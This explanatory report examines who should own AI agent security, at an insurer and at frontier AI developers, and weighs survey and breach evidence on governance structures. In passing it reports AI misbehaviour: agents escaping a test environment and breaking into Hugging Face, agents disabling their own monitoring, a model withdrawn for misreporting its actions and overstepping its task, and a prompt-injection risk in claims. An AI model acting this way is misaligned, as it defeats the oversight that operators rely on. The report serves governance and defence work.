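An engineer let the agent send calendar invitations for a trial that ends on April 18. The operator and the architect sign their reviews on June 30 and September 30, each time reporting no permissions to remove. On October 12, the internal auditor asks the administrators of the mailbox, the policy database and the payment system for a list of what the agent can do. It can still send invitations, although the logs show that it last did so 177 days ago.

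Nobody lied on the forms, but the reviewers had worked from the inventory, and the engineer had never added the calendar permission to it. The compliance officer had two signed forms, both submitted on time, and no reason to doubt them.

A useful audit finding covers the rule, the breach, its cause, its possible effect and the remedy. Here the breach is a permission that remained in place after two reviews, and the cause is a review procedure that didn't include checking the live systems. A hidden instruction in a claim could have made the agent send policy details to an outsider in an invitation. The AI leader, who is accountable for permissions, removes the permission the same day and has 30 days to change the procedure so that each review starts with a fresh list of permissions from the live systems. The compliance officer must ask for that list along with the form. The auditor repeats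 the test after the next review.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signed policy | Management agreed on a rule | Whether anyone follows it |
| A signed review form | Someone signed it on that date | What they compared |
| A dated list from the live systems | What the agent could do at that moment | What changed the next day |
| A failed attempt to send an invitation | The permission is gone | Whether other routes are open |

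Michael Petrov of Digital Edge Ventures says in SC Media that "a policy is not a control". A company can ban staff from pasting confidential data into public AI tools and still not know whether they obey. Gu makes the same argument about privacy in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*. If a tool is approved for one purpose, access rights and monitoring rules have to reflect that limit, or staff may quietly use the tool for others. The insurer's extension to household claims happened this way.

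There are only four permission reviews a year, so the auditor can inspect them all, but has to sample the daily checks. If the operators skipped the payment check on one day in ten, the records for 25 randomly chosen days would have about a 93% chance of including at least one gap.

### Does compliance make systems safer?

One argument for compliance-led security is that it forces companies to write down who is responsible for what. An auditor who asks for the name of the person accountable for an AI agent's permissions will not accept "the AI team". Without that question, the CISO and the AI leader could leave the matter unsettled for years, as many companies have. An outside deadline also helps a CISO get money for dull work such as keeping logs.

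Critics reply that the checks are too slow. If engineers edit the system prompt weekly, an annual audit examines only one of about 52 versions. Petrov warns that a risk assessment from three months ago may already be out of date. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC also thinks validation at a single point in time may not be enough for systems that change with model updates, prompts or suppliers' modifications.

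Slow checks can also discourage sensible trials. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, has asked how its examinations can distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. An examiner with a fixed checklist might mark down a bank for testing an agent on 50 harmless cases and pass another bank whose paperwork was in order.

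The critics are right that periodic checks are too infrequent for settings, but their objection applies less to ownership. An annual check of who is accountable is frequent enough, because the head of claims may hold the job for five years. But permissions, prompts and model versions can change in an afternoon. A wrong permission that appears at a random time between quarterly reviews lasts about six and a half weeks on average, even if the next review always catches it.

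### Continuous evidence and what it costs

Software could collect the evidence instead. Every night, a program could list the agent's permissions in all three systems, compare them with the approved list and alert the CISO's analysts to any difference. It would have flagged the calendar permission the day after the engineer granted it.

The quarterly review takes the operator and the architect half a day each, or 32 hours a year in total. Suppose an engineer needs four weeks (160 hours) to build the nightly check, and it then produces ten false alarms a week that take 15 minutes each to dismiss. The check would add 290 hours of work in the first year and 130 in each later year. The insurer would still need the quarterly review, because the check can detect a permission that nobody approved but can't determine whether the agent still needs an approved one.

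The extra hours are probably worth it for an agent that pays claims. If a faulty permission let an attacker take the $20,000 daily cap every day for six and a half weeks, and nothing else caught it, the insurer would lose about $900,000. A yearly check is enough for a tool that tidies meeting notes. The insurer can also spread the building cost over later agents that use the same systems.

AI could help with the reading. In August 2026, NIST published a draft guide to using generative AI to compare a company's policies and evidence with the Cybersecurity Framework. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* notes that NIST does not regard its examples as a method of assurance and wants qualified staff to review the output. A model could find a missing form among hundreds, but it would have missed the calendar permission, as the compliance officer did, if it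 had only the forms to read.

Continuous checks create their own risks. The program needs access to every system it inspects, so it should be able to read settings but not change them. Its records may contain customers' details, which the insurer then has to protect. The AI team must not be able to switch the program off. Analysts who see ten false alarms a week may stop checking the alerts. The auditor can test for this by having an administrator give the agent a harmless, unapproved permission without telling the analysts, then timing how long they take to ask about it.

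## How frontier AI developers divide the work

The insurer can check its agent's permissions every night, but it relies on its supplier to guard the model weights. If the supplier is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the strongest models, it must divide the same jobs as the insurer and also deal with several extra problems.

A frontier model's weights are worth stealing because a thief who copies them can also remove most of the safeguards, as ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* points out. But the developer can't cut off all access to the weights, because researchers need them every day to train and study the model. Frontier developers also use AI agents almost as staff, to write code and run experiments inside the company's network, often with more access than a new employee would get.

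Release decisions carry higher stakes too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets laws on advanced AI, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The insurer's head of claims can accept a possible loss of $20,000 a day because the insurer would bear it, but an executive who accepts a risk of 50 deaths does so on behalf of people who have no say. This is the best reason for involving boards and outsiders.

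### Who decides on a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

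The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as extra oversight for special cases. The exception is sensible, since every developer can make this argument about its rivals. But the RSO also interprets the policy, so they probably have a lot of influence over when the exception applies.

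Anthropic's RSO approves releases, checks major contracts and receives complaints that the company has broken its own policy, so some complaints may concern the RSO's own decisions. The insurer's CISO has a similar conflict when reporting on the CISO's own controls. Anthropic lets staff complain to an executive who does not report to the RSO, and it also sends complaints about the RSO to a board member. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, so many people could challenge a misleading one. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

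Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

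Internal testers can stop a product at OpenAI. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. The predecessor was less than a month old, so the cancellation probably did OpenAI less harm than it would have if the predecessor had been older. The case doesn't show what would happen if researchers objected to a model that the company badly needed.

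OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The report mentions a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers, but not the CISO. That is odd, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment two months earlier.

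Less is public about Google DeepMind. ConductAtlas reports that its safety framework requires a "corporate governance body" to approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a documented argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section that Google added in April 2026 thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Demis Hassabis has stepped down as chief executive, according to a headline in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

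The entries marked "unclear" below are points on which public information is thin or missing.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | No place in the approval procedure for risk reports | May propose changes to the governance framework; say in releases unclear | Say in releases unclear |
| Officer or committee for the safety framework | RSO approves, jointly with the chief executive | Safety Advisory Group recommends | A corporate governance body approves; membership unclear |
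| Internal red team | Attacks the safeguards; reporting line unclear | Tests safeguards and security controls; reporting line unclear | Unclear |
| Chief executive | Approves, jointly with the RSO | Leadership accepts or rejects recommendations | Unclear |
| Board | Receives decisions; must approve some, with the trust | Safety and Security Committee oversees decisions | Unclear |

The developers have named security chiefs with their own teams. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, for example, identified John "Four" Flynn as Google DeepMind's head of security and privacy in 2025. But these frameworks show more clearly who judges a model's dangers than who can refuse a release because its weights are poorly guarded, whereas at the insurer, the CISO signs the release gate.

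### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scale for weight security. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 should stop professionals who attack whatever looks easy, and SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations.

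Developers rarely rate their own security with a number. Google's framework now has a standard called "Security Level 2+", according to Frontier Risk. If the number follows RAND's scale, as the name suggests, the standard falls short of the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. OpenAI lists certificates, such as ISO 27001 for information security, but these don't show which attackers it could keep out. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its own "ASL-3" standard.

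Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 on RAND's scale for models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

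This argument is stronger for pausing than for security, since better security protects a company's own weights whatever its rivals do. Still, a state that wanted a strong model could steal it from the least secure company that had one, so SL4 at a single company would help most if that company were clearly ahead. Anthropic has committed that, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

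Much of the work of guarding model weights is organisational. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access in detail and requires approval by more than one person. It also reviews access controls regularly and screens employees and contractors. It doesn't publish who gives the approvals or how many people can access the weights.

The second approver has to be independent of the first. Suppose each approver lets through one in 20 improper requests. If they judge independently, one in 400 gets past both, but if the second signs whatever the first has signed, the figure is still one in 20. The second is likely to do that if both are researchers on the same late project. A research manager could instead confirm that the requester needs the weights, while a security engineer outside the research department checks where the copy will go and when the access expires.

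Separating security from research can delay research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI cut back permanent access rights, isolated untrusted code and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and many other jobs waited until engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays. A research director with a deadline would have found it hard to order these measures, which is a good reason to give the decision to someone else. But security engineers who don't understand the research may block harmless work, so they need researchers' advice.

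Even the chief executive should not be able to bypass the controls on the strongest models. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict every insider's ability to get around usage rules, including the chief executive's. A CISO can enforce this rule only if the board will back the CISO's refusals. When the insurer renews its contract with the supplier, it could ask who approves access to the model trained on its claims and whether that person can refuse a senior executive.

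### What the rules require

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for their models. The Code's safety and security chapter has a commitment on allocating responsibility. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the commitment's parts: defining responsibilities, providing resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code divides the responsibilities into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the measures are adequate. This division is close to the three lines with a board above them.

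California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires less detail. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and how internal governance ensures they follow the framework. A company can comply with the law without naming one accountable person.

OpenAI assigns compliance with SB 53 to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. If OpenAI's American staff train and secure the models, as seems likely, those directors may be held responsible for things they can't change. CISOs have the same complaint, on a smaller scale. The directors would need at least the power to stop a release in the EU.

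The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed on September 29, 2026, is closer to an organisation chart. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
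2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
4. An independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories must have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by December 31 and announce by then how they will implement the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by January 31.

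The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can choose an auditor and agree on what to examine, so two clean reports may reflect very different audits. The accord is still better than a policy that only affirms that safety matters, because an outsider can check in January whether a company has an internal team and whether its board committee has met.

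### Assessors inside the building

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have brought outside assessors into their companies, on different terms. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

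In November, OpenAI named four assessors, each with a separate subject. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

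The terms for Apollo are the best documented of the four, partly because thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length.

| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Apollo: six people for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and documents, depending on the assessor |
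| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Publication | No prior approval | Apollo: two reports, but what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
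| Reply to redactions | METR can describe them and say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR works at both companies, so differences in its access come from the companies' terms rather than its competence. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

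Limits on conversations may matter more than limits on documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

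OpenAI has a fair reason to want employees' statements confirmed, since one engineer may be mistaken. But an engineer might tell Apollo that on-call staff let a suspicious test continue, as they did on June 27. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. At Anthropic, METR could publish the engineer's account unless it fell under a permitted redaction.

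Even with better access, six people don't have enough time to examine a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. He points out that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident were also short of time. Mother Jones reported that they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

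The companies also choose their assessors. Anthropic has written stricter rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for revenue, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule and have its board committee choose the reviewer instead of the executives under review.

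### When the insider is an AI agent

The best-known incidents at frontier developers involved agents that reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic has reported four such cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Agents can also damage their own company's defences. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

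Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued the same month that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. His argument suggests that the CISO should be the owner, because security departments already run programmes against dishonest or careless employees. The usual measures in those programmes, such as narrow permissions and complete logs, also suit agents.

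The comparison between agents and employees has limits. Fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains most employees but may not restrain an agent. If a model has a hidden fault, 500 copies of it would probably all share that fault, which would be unlikely among 500 employees. A security analyst may also not recognise odd behaviour in a model, as OpenAI found in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

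The main alternative is to make research leaders responsible. Under OpenAI's September proposal, the leaders of a training run would answer for its safety case and for the response to incidents, and their performance reviews would reflect this. They can change how a model learns, which the CISO can't. But they have the same conflict of interest as the insurer's AI leader, because monitoring slows the run. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

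It is probably best to make the research leader accountable for what the agents do in a run, and the CISO accountable for the limits around them: permissions, logs, monitoring and the means to stop them. Safety researchers should read the alerts alongside the CISO's analysts and judge whether a model is inclined to deceive. Relaxing the monitoring should require approval from two people outside the research team, and an agent should not count as one of them.

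This division becomes harder to maintain as agents take over the CISO's work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and by AI systems. If the model that reads the logs has the same fault as the model that produced them, it may miss the behaviour it should report. The internal team that the accord requires could test for this by planting violations, much as the insurer's auditor could test claims handlers by submitting false claims.

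## What the evidence says about which structures work

The frontier developers' release rules and the insurer's release gate both rest mainly on arguments about incentives. Someone would have to count what goes wrong under each arrangement to show that one works better.

Good evidence would compare measured incidents or losses at organisations that divide the work differently but are otherwise similar in size, industry and AI systems. Suppose big companies appoint a head of AI security and small ones don't, and the big companies run 50 agents each while the small ones run two. The big companies will probably have more incidents even if their heads of AI security are excellent.

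No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well different ways of dividing responsibility for AI security work. One reason is that the jobs are so new. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that IANS and Artico Search added questions about AI to their survey of security organisations only in 2026.

Incidents are also hard to count. HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security products, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders. Of these, 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the past year, and 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of backlash. A well-run company may also notice a larger share of its breaches. For example, 100 companies with a clear owner for AI security might suffer 20 breaches and notice 18, while 100 companies without one suffer 30 and notice 15. The companies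 without a clear owner would then record fewer breaches despite suffering more.

### The survey of 113 CISOs

The closest thing to a test of structure is a survey of 113 CISOs that IANS and Artico Search ran in April and May 2026. The CISOs rated their current AI risk from 1 to 10 and said whether they expected to manage that risk effectively over the next 24 months. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their risk at 3.7 on average, and those with immature programmes at 7.8.

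Expectations were much less closely related to maturity than to how companies were organised. The optimists and the pessimists were only 12 points apart on maturity.

| What the CISO reported | Optimists | Pessimists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% | 34 |
| Senior leaders with a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% | 32 |
| A security team that uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% | 32 |
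| A fully staffed security team | 41% | 9% | 32 |
| Control of the AI security budget | 81% | 50% | 31 |

The staffing row follows Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*. The IANS press release has "understaffed" where Lagonsin has "fully staffed", which would mean the optimists had the worse-staffed teams. The press release also gives the gap as 38 points, although 41 minus 9 is 32.

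Press reports say 80% of optimistic CISOs have leaders with a fair or good understanding, compared with 48% of pessimistic CISOs, a gap of 32 points. On its website, IANS advertises "one leadership factor" that swings optimism by 64 points, but it doesn't name the factor or give the percentages behind it. The factor may be the same one, scored differently. Subtracting the share of leaders without a fair or good understanding from the share with one gives 60 points for optimists (80% minus 20%) and -4 for pessimists (48% minus 52%), a difference of 64 points. Or IANS may have compared how many CISOs were optimistic under the best-informed and the worst-informed leaders. The 32-point gap is the one to use because both of its percentages are public.

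The sample is small. If the optimists and the pessimists each made up about half of the 113, the margin of error on the 34-point ownership gap would be

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 56.5 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 56.5) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 17 to 51 points. The groups may not have been equal. ThreatCluster's *CISOs Face Growing AI Security Risks Amid Improving Cyber Resilience* (2026), an automated news summary, puts the optimists at 41%, or about 46 people. If all the others were pessimists, the margin hardly changes, but if only 30 were pessimists and the rest were neutral, it grows to about 22 points.

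Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the ownership gap. The survey still cannot show that ownership matters more than budgets or staffing, because the five gaps in the table differ by at most three points. The calculation also treats the 113 respondents as a random sample of CISOs, but CISOs who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

A larger problem is that the survey measured confidence, not breaches. If the insurer's CISO hires testers who find a dozen serious flaws in the claims agent, that CISO will feel less confident than a rival who never looked, and most companies have never tested their AI security. TechCentral.ie's *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* describes a Proofpoint survey of 1,600 CISOs. About 86% thought their controls gave adequate protection against risks from AI and other modern ways of working, yet more than 75% feared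 that employees were using AI in ways that could expose company data, so at least 61% must have held both views.

Clear ownership may give CISOs good reason for confidence, but cause and effect could also run the other way, because a CISO whom the board already trusts is more likely to get a clear mandate and a budget. A company with only two simple AI tools may find it easy both to name an owner and to feel safe. And because the same person described the company and predicted its future, an optimistic CISO may have given favorable answers to both questions. Asking the head of claims who owns AI security, and the CISO how confident they are, would remove that last problem.

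IANS and Artico both earn their money from security leaders. Steve Martano, who works with both, said most data on AI risk reflects vendors' views, while this survey came from practitioners. That is an advantage, but CISOs also stand to gain from a finding that favours giving them the budget.

### What HiddenLayer and IBM measured

In the HiddenLayer survey, 73% of respondents reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls, yet only a tenth to a quarter of organisations seem to have no single accountable leader. Both figures can be right, because two departments may argue over a control even when the company has named an accountable leader.

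The published results don't show whether the companies with conflict had more breaches. HiddenLayer could check this, since about 180 of its respondents reported conflict and 70 did not. Without that comparison, the 73% figure is evidence only that such disputes are common. HiddenLayer also sells tools for finding, testing and monitoring AI systems, so it benefits from the impression that AI security is in disarray.

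IBM's yearly study of data breaches is larger and covers real incidents. For the latest edition, which IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous edition. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. Of all 602 organisations, only 40% applied access controls to AI models and data.

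Those percentages allow a rough comparison.

| | With AI access controls | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related breach | 10 | 116 | 126 |
| Other breach only | 231 | 245 | 476 |
| Total | 241 | 361 | 602 |
| Share with an AI-related breach | 4% | 32% | 21% |

The eightfold difference probably exaggerates what the controls achieve. The two questions may have defined access controls differently, and people who have just investigated an AI breach are more likely to call their controls inadequate. The table also leaves out every company that had no breach. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM sells identity and encryption products, which the findings favour.

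Even if access controls work as well as the table suggests, their success doesn't show which structure works. At the insurer, the CISO, the AI leader or an engineer who reports to both could have restricted the agent's lookups. The causes of the breaches are slightly better evidence about who should be in charge. IBM found that the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Whoever owns AI security therefore needs authority over systems that the AI team may not run.

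The governance figures are weaker evidence. ComplexDiscovery reports that 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy in place, with 35% having none at all and 33% still writing one. Showing that a policy helps prevent breaches would also require the figure for organisations that weren't breached. If 68% of those lack a policy too, the figures show no link between having a policy and avoiding a breach.

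In the survey, 19% of the organisations reported that their governance and security teams coordinated their work. ComplexDiscovery notes that respondents chose from a list and could tick several items, so the other 81% may include some whose teams do work together. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's warning that poor collaboration "could lead to blind spots, policy conflicts, and slower response times". This prediction is plausible and consistent with OpenAI's trouble with warnings that crossed team boundaries, but a comparison of response times would be better evidence.

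IBM comes closest to measuring structure in its estimates of what makes a breach cheaper or dearer. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) compared 30 factors, of which 21 went with lower costs. These are the ones that bear most on how a company divides the work:

| Factor | Difference in the cost of a breach | Rank among the 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Security built into software development (DevSecOps) | –$227,192 | 1 |
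| Offensive security testing | –$184,109 | 13 |
| AI governance policies | –$147,097 | 18 |
| CISO appointed | –$113,840 | 20 |
| Board-level oversight | –$110,772 | 21 |

IBM looked at each factor in isolation, but the factors overlap, so its figures don't show that a CISO saves $113,840 or that testers save more. Adding up all 21 differences gives $3.8 million, or 85% of the average breach cost of $4.44 million, which is more than good practices could save. Companies with a CISO also tend to have encryption, trained staff and money, so the difference for each factor includes some of the effect of the others. For the same reason, DevSecOps ranking first only mildly supports designing security in early, and doesn't support the old claim that late fixes cost 100 times more.

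The ranking of cost reducers is also unstable. Identity and access management was 11th in 2025 and second in 2026. Offensive testing was 13th in the worldwide sample of 2025 but first in the Indian sample of 2026, according to IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026). The study also covers only organisations that had a breach, so it leaves out CISOs who prevent breaches altogether.

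*Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), a survey of 302 CISOs by the consultancy BCG, asked about harm. It compared 18 respondents who had at least seven AI security controls in use with 26 who had three or fewer, and concluded that having many controls was associated with less damage from AI threats. With groups this small, chance could produce a gap of up to about 30 percentage points. BCG also didn't ask who ran the controls.

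### Research on security in general

Academic studies have examined how organisations arrange ordinary cybersecurity, sometimes using recorded breaches as the outcome. The most relevant, *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020), followed 504 US universities and colleges over four years and compared those that made IT decisions centrally with those that left more of them to departments. The centralised institutions had fewer breaches. The difference was larger where the computing environment was more varied, and largest at public universities and those that did more research.

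A physics department that sets up its own server is in much the same position as a claims department that extends an AI agent to handle burst-pipe claims. A company that uses AI tools from a dozen suppliers also has a varied environment, so it might benefit more than most from making decisions centrally.

The university finding applies only partly to AI security. The universities chose their own arrangements, and those that centralised may have differed in other ways that also reduced breaches. The breaches happened before organisations gave language models access to payments. Central control of IT also does not necessarily mean control by the CISO, since a CIO or an AI leader could hold the same power. The study supports having a single inventory and a single set of rules for AI systems, whoever enforces them.

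Expertise at the top also seems to help. In *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021), Haislip, Lim and Pinsker found that companies whose senior executives had IT expertise reported fewer breaches. They argued that senior executives share responsibility for the risk and that none of them can manage it alone. The result fits what optimistic CISOs told IANS about their leaders, and reported breaches are a much better measure than confidence. However, a company that picks a technically trained chief executive may also spend more on security, and a background in databases may not help an executive judge a claims agent.

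Reported breaches can be a misleading measure of whether a security structure works. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach. Recently formed committees accounted for the pattern, which weakened as committees became established. Boards may set up committees when they expect trouble, or new committees may uncover breaches that nobody had noticed. A new head of AI security could also uncover more incidents, so a company that judged the post by its first year's incidents might abolish it even though it was working.

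*The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions on information security outcomes* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) found that the two functions had a better relationship where the CISO reported independently of the IT department. A better relationship was associated with more reported weaknesses in controls and more detected security incidents, including incidents caught before they did serious harm.

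This somewhat supports moving the CISO out of IT, where most CISOs still report, but the evidence is about detection, not how many attacks succeed. The finding probably carries over to AI fairly well, because the insurer's auditor depends on the CISO's analysts for logs and explanations, just as an auditor of ordinary software does. None of these studies covers the choice between a CISO and an AI leader, because the AI leader's job hardly existed when the researchers collected their data.

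### How well the evidence supports each claim

| Claim | Best evidence | What is missing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control reduces breaches | Breaches at 504 universities and colleges | Any comparison involving AI systems | Moderate |
| Independent testing reduces losses | Testers find real flaws, and breaches cost less at companies that test | A comparison of independent testers with in-house ones | Moderate for testing, weak for independence |
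| One clear owner improves security | A 34-point gap between optimistic and pessimistic CISOs | Any measured incidents | Weak |
| A dedicated head of AI security improves it | None | Nearly everything | None yet |

Central control comes first because it is the only one of the four supported by a large comparison of actual breaches. The evidence does not support sending every small decision to headquarters. Microsoft's deputy CISOs combine common rules with specialists inside each product group, and nobody has compared that arrangement with full centralisation.

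Testing is supported by the most direct evidence from AI systems, since red teams and competitions have repeatedly made real models misbehave. This evidence shows that testers find flaws, but it doesn't show that companies have smaller losses as a result. The case for independent testers still rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

The case for clear ownership rests more on reasoning than on data. Nobody has published a good argument for leaving ownership vague, but the CISOs Splunk surveyed did see value in sharing accountability for some tasks. Express Computer's *Agentic AI takes centre stage in CISOs’ path to digital resilience* reports that 55% found shared accountability most valuable for security budgets and funding, and 49% for access to security data. These are also opinions, and they are compatible with having a single named owner.

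The available data can hardly support a conclusion about whether having a dedicated head of AI security works. Hinton reports that only 73 of the 514 CISOs who answered the questions on AI worked at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more. The 18% of those companies with a dedicated head therefore number about 13, and one incident at one of them would change the group's breach rate by about eight points. Hinton also clarifies that Infosecurity Magazine's earlier figure of 6% for companies with revenue below $1 billion counts only dedicated posts. Another 38% combine the role with another job, so a company the insurer's size is much less unusual in having a head of AI security than the 6% suggests. Artico is a recruiter and would gain if more companies created such posts.

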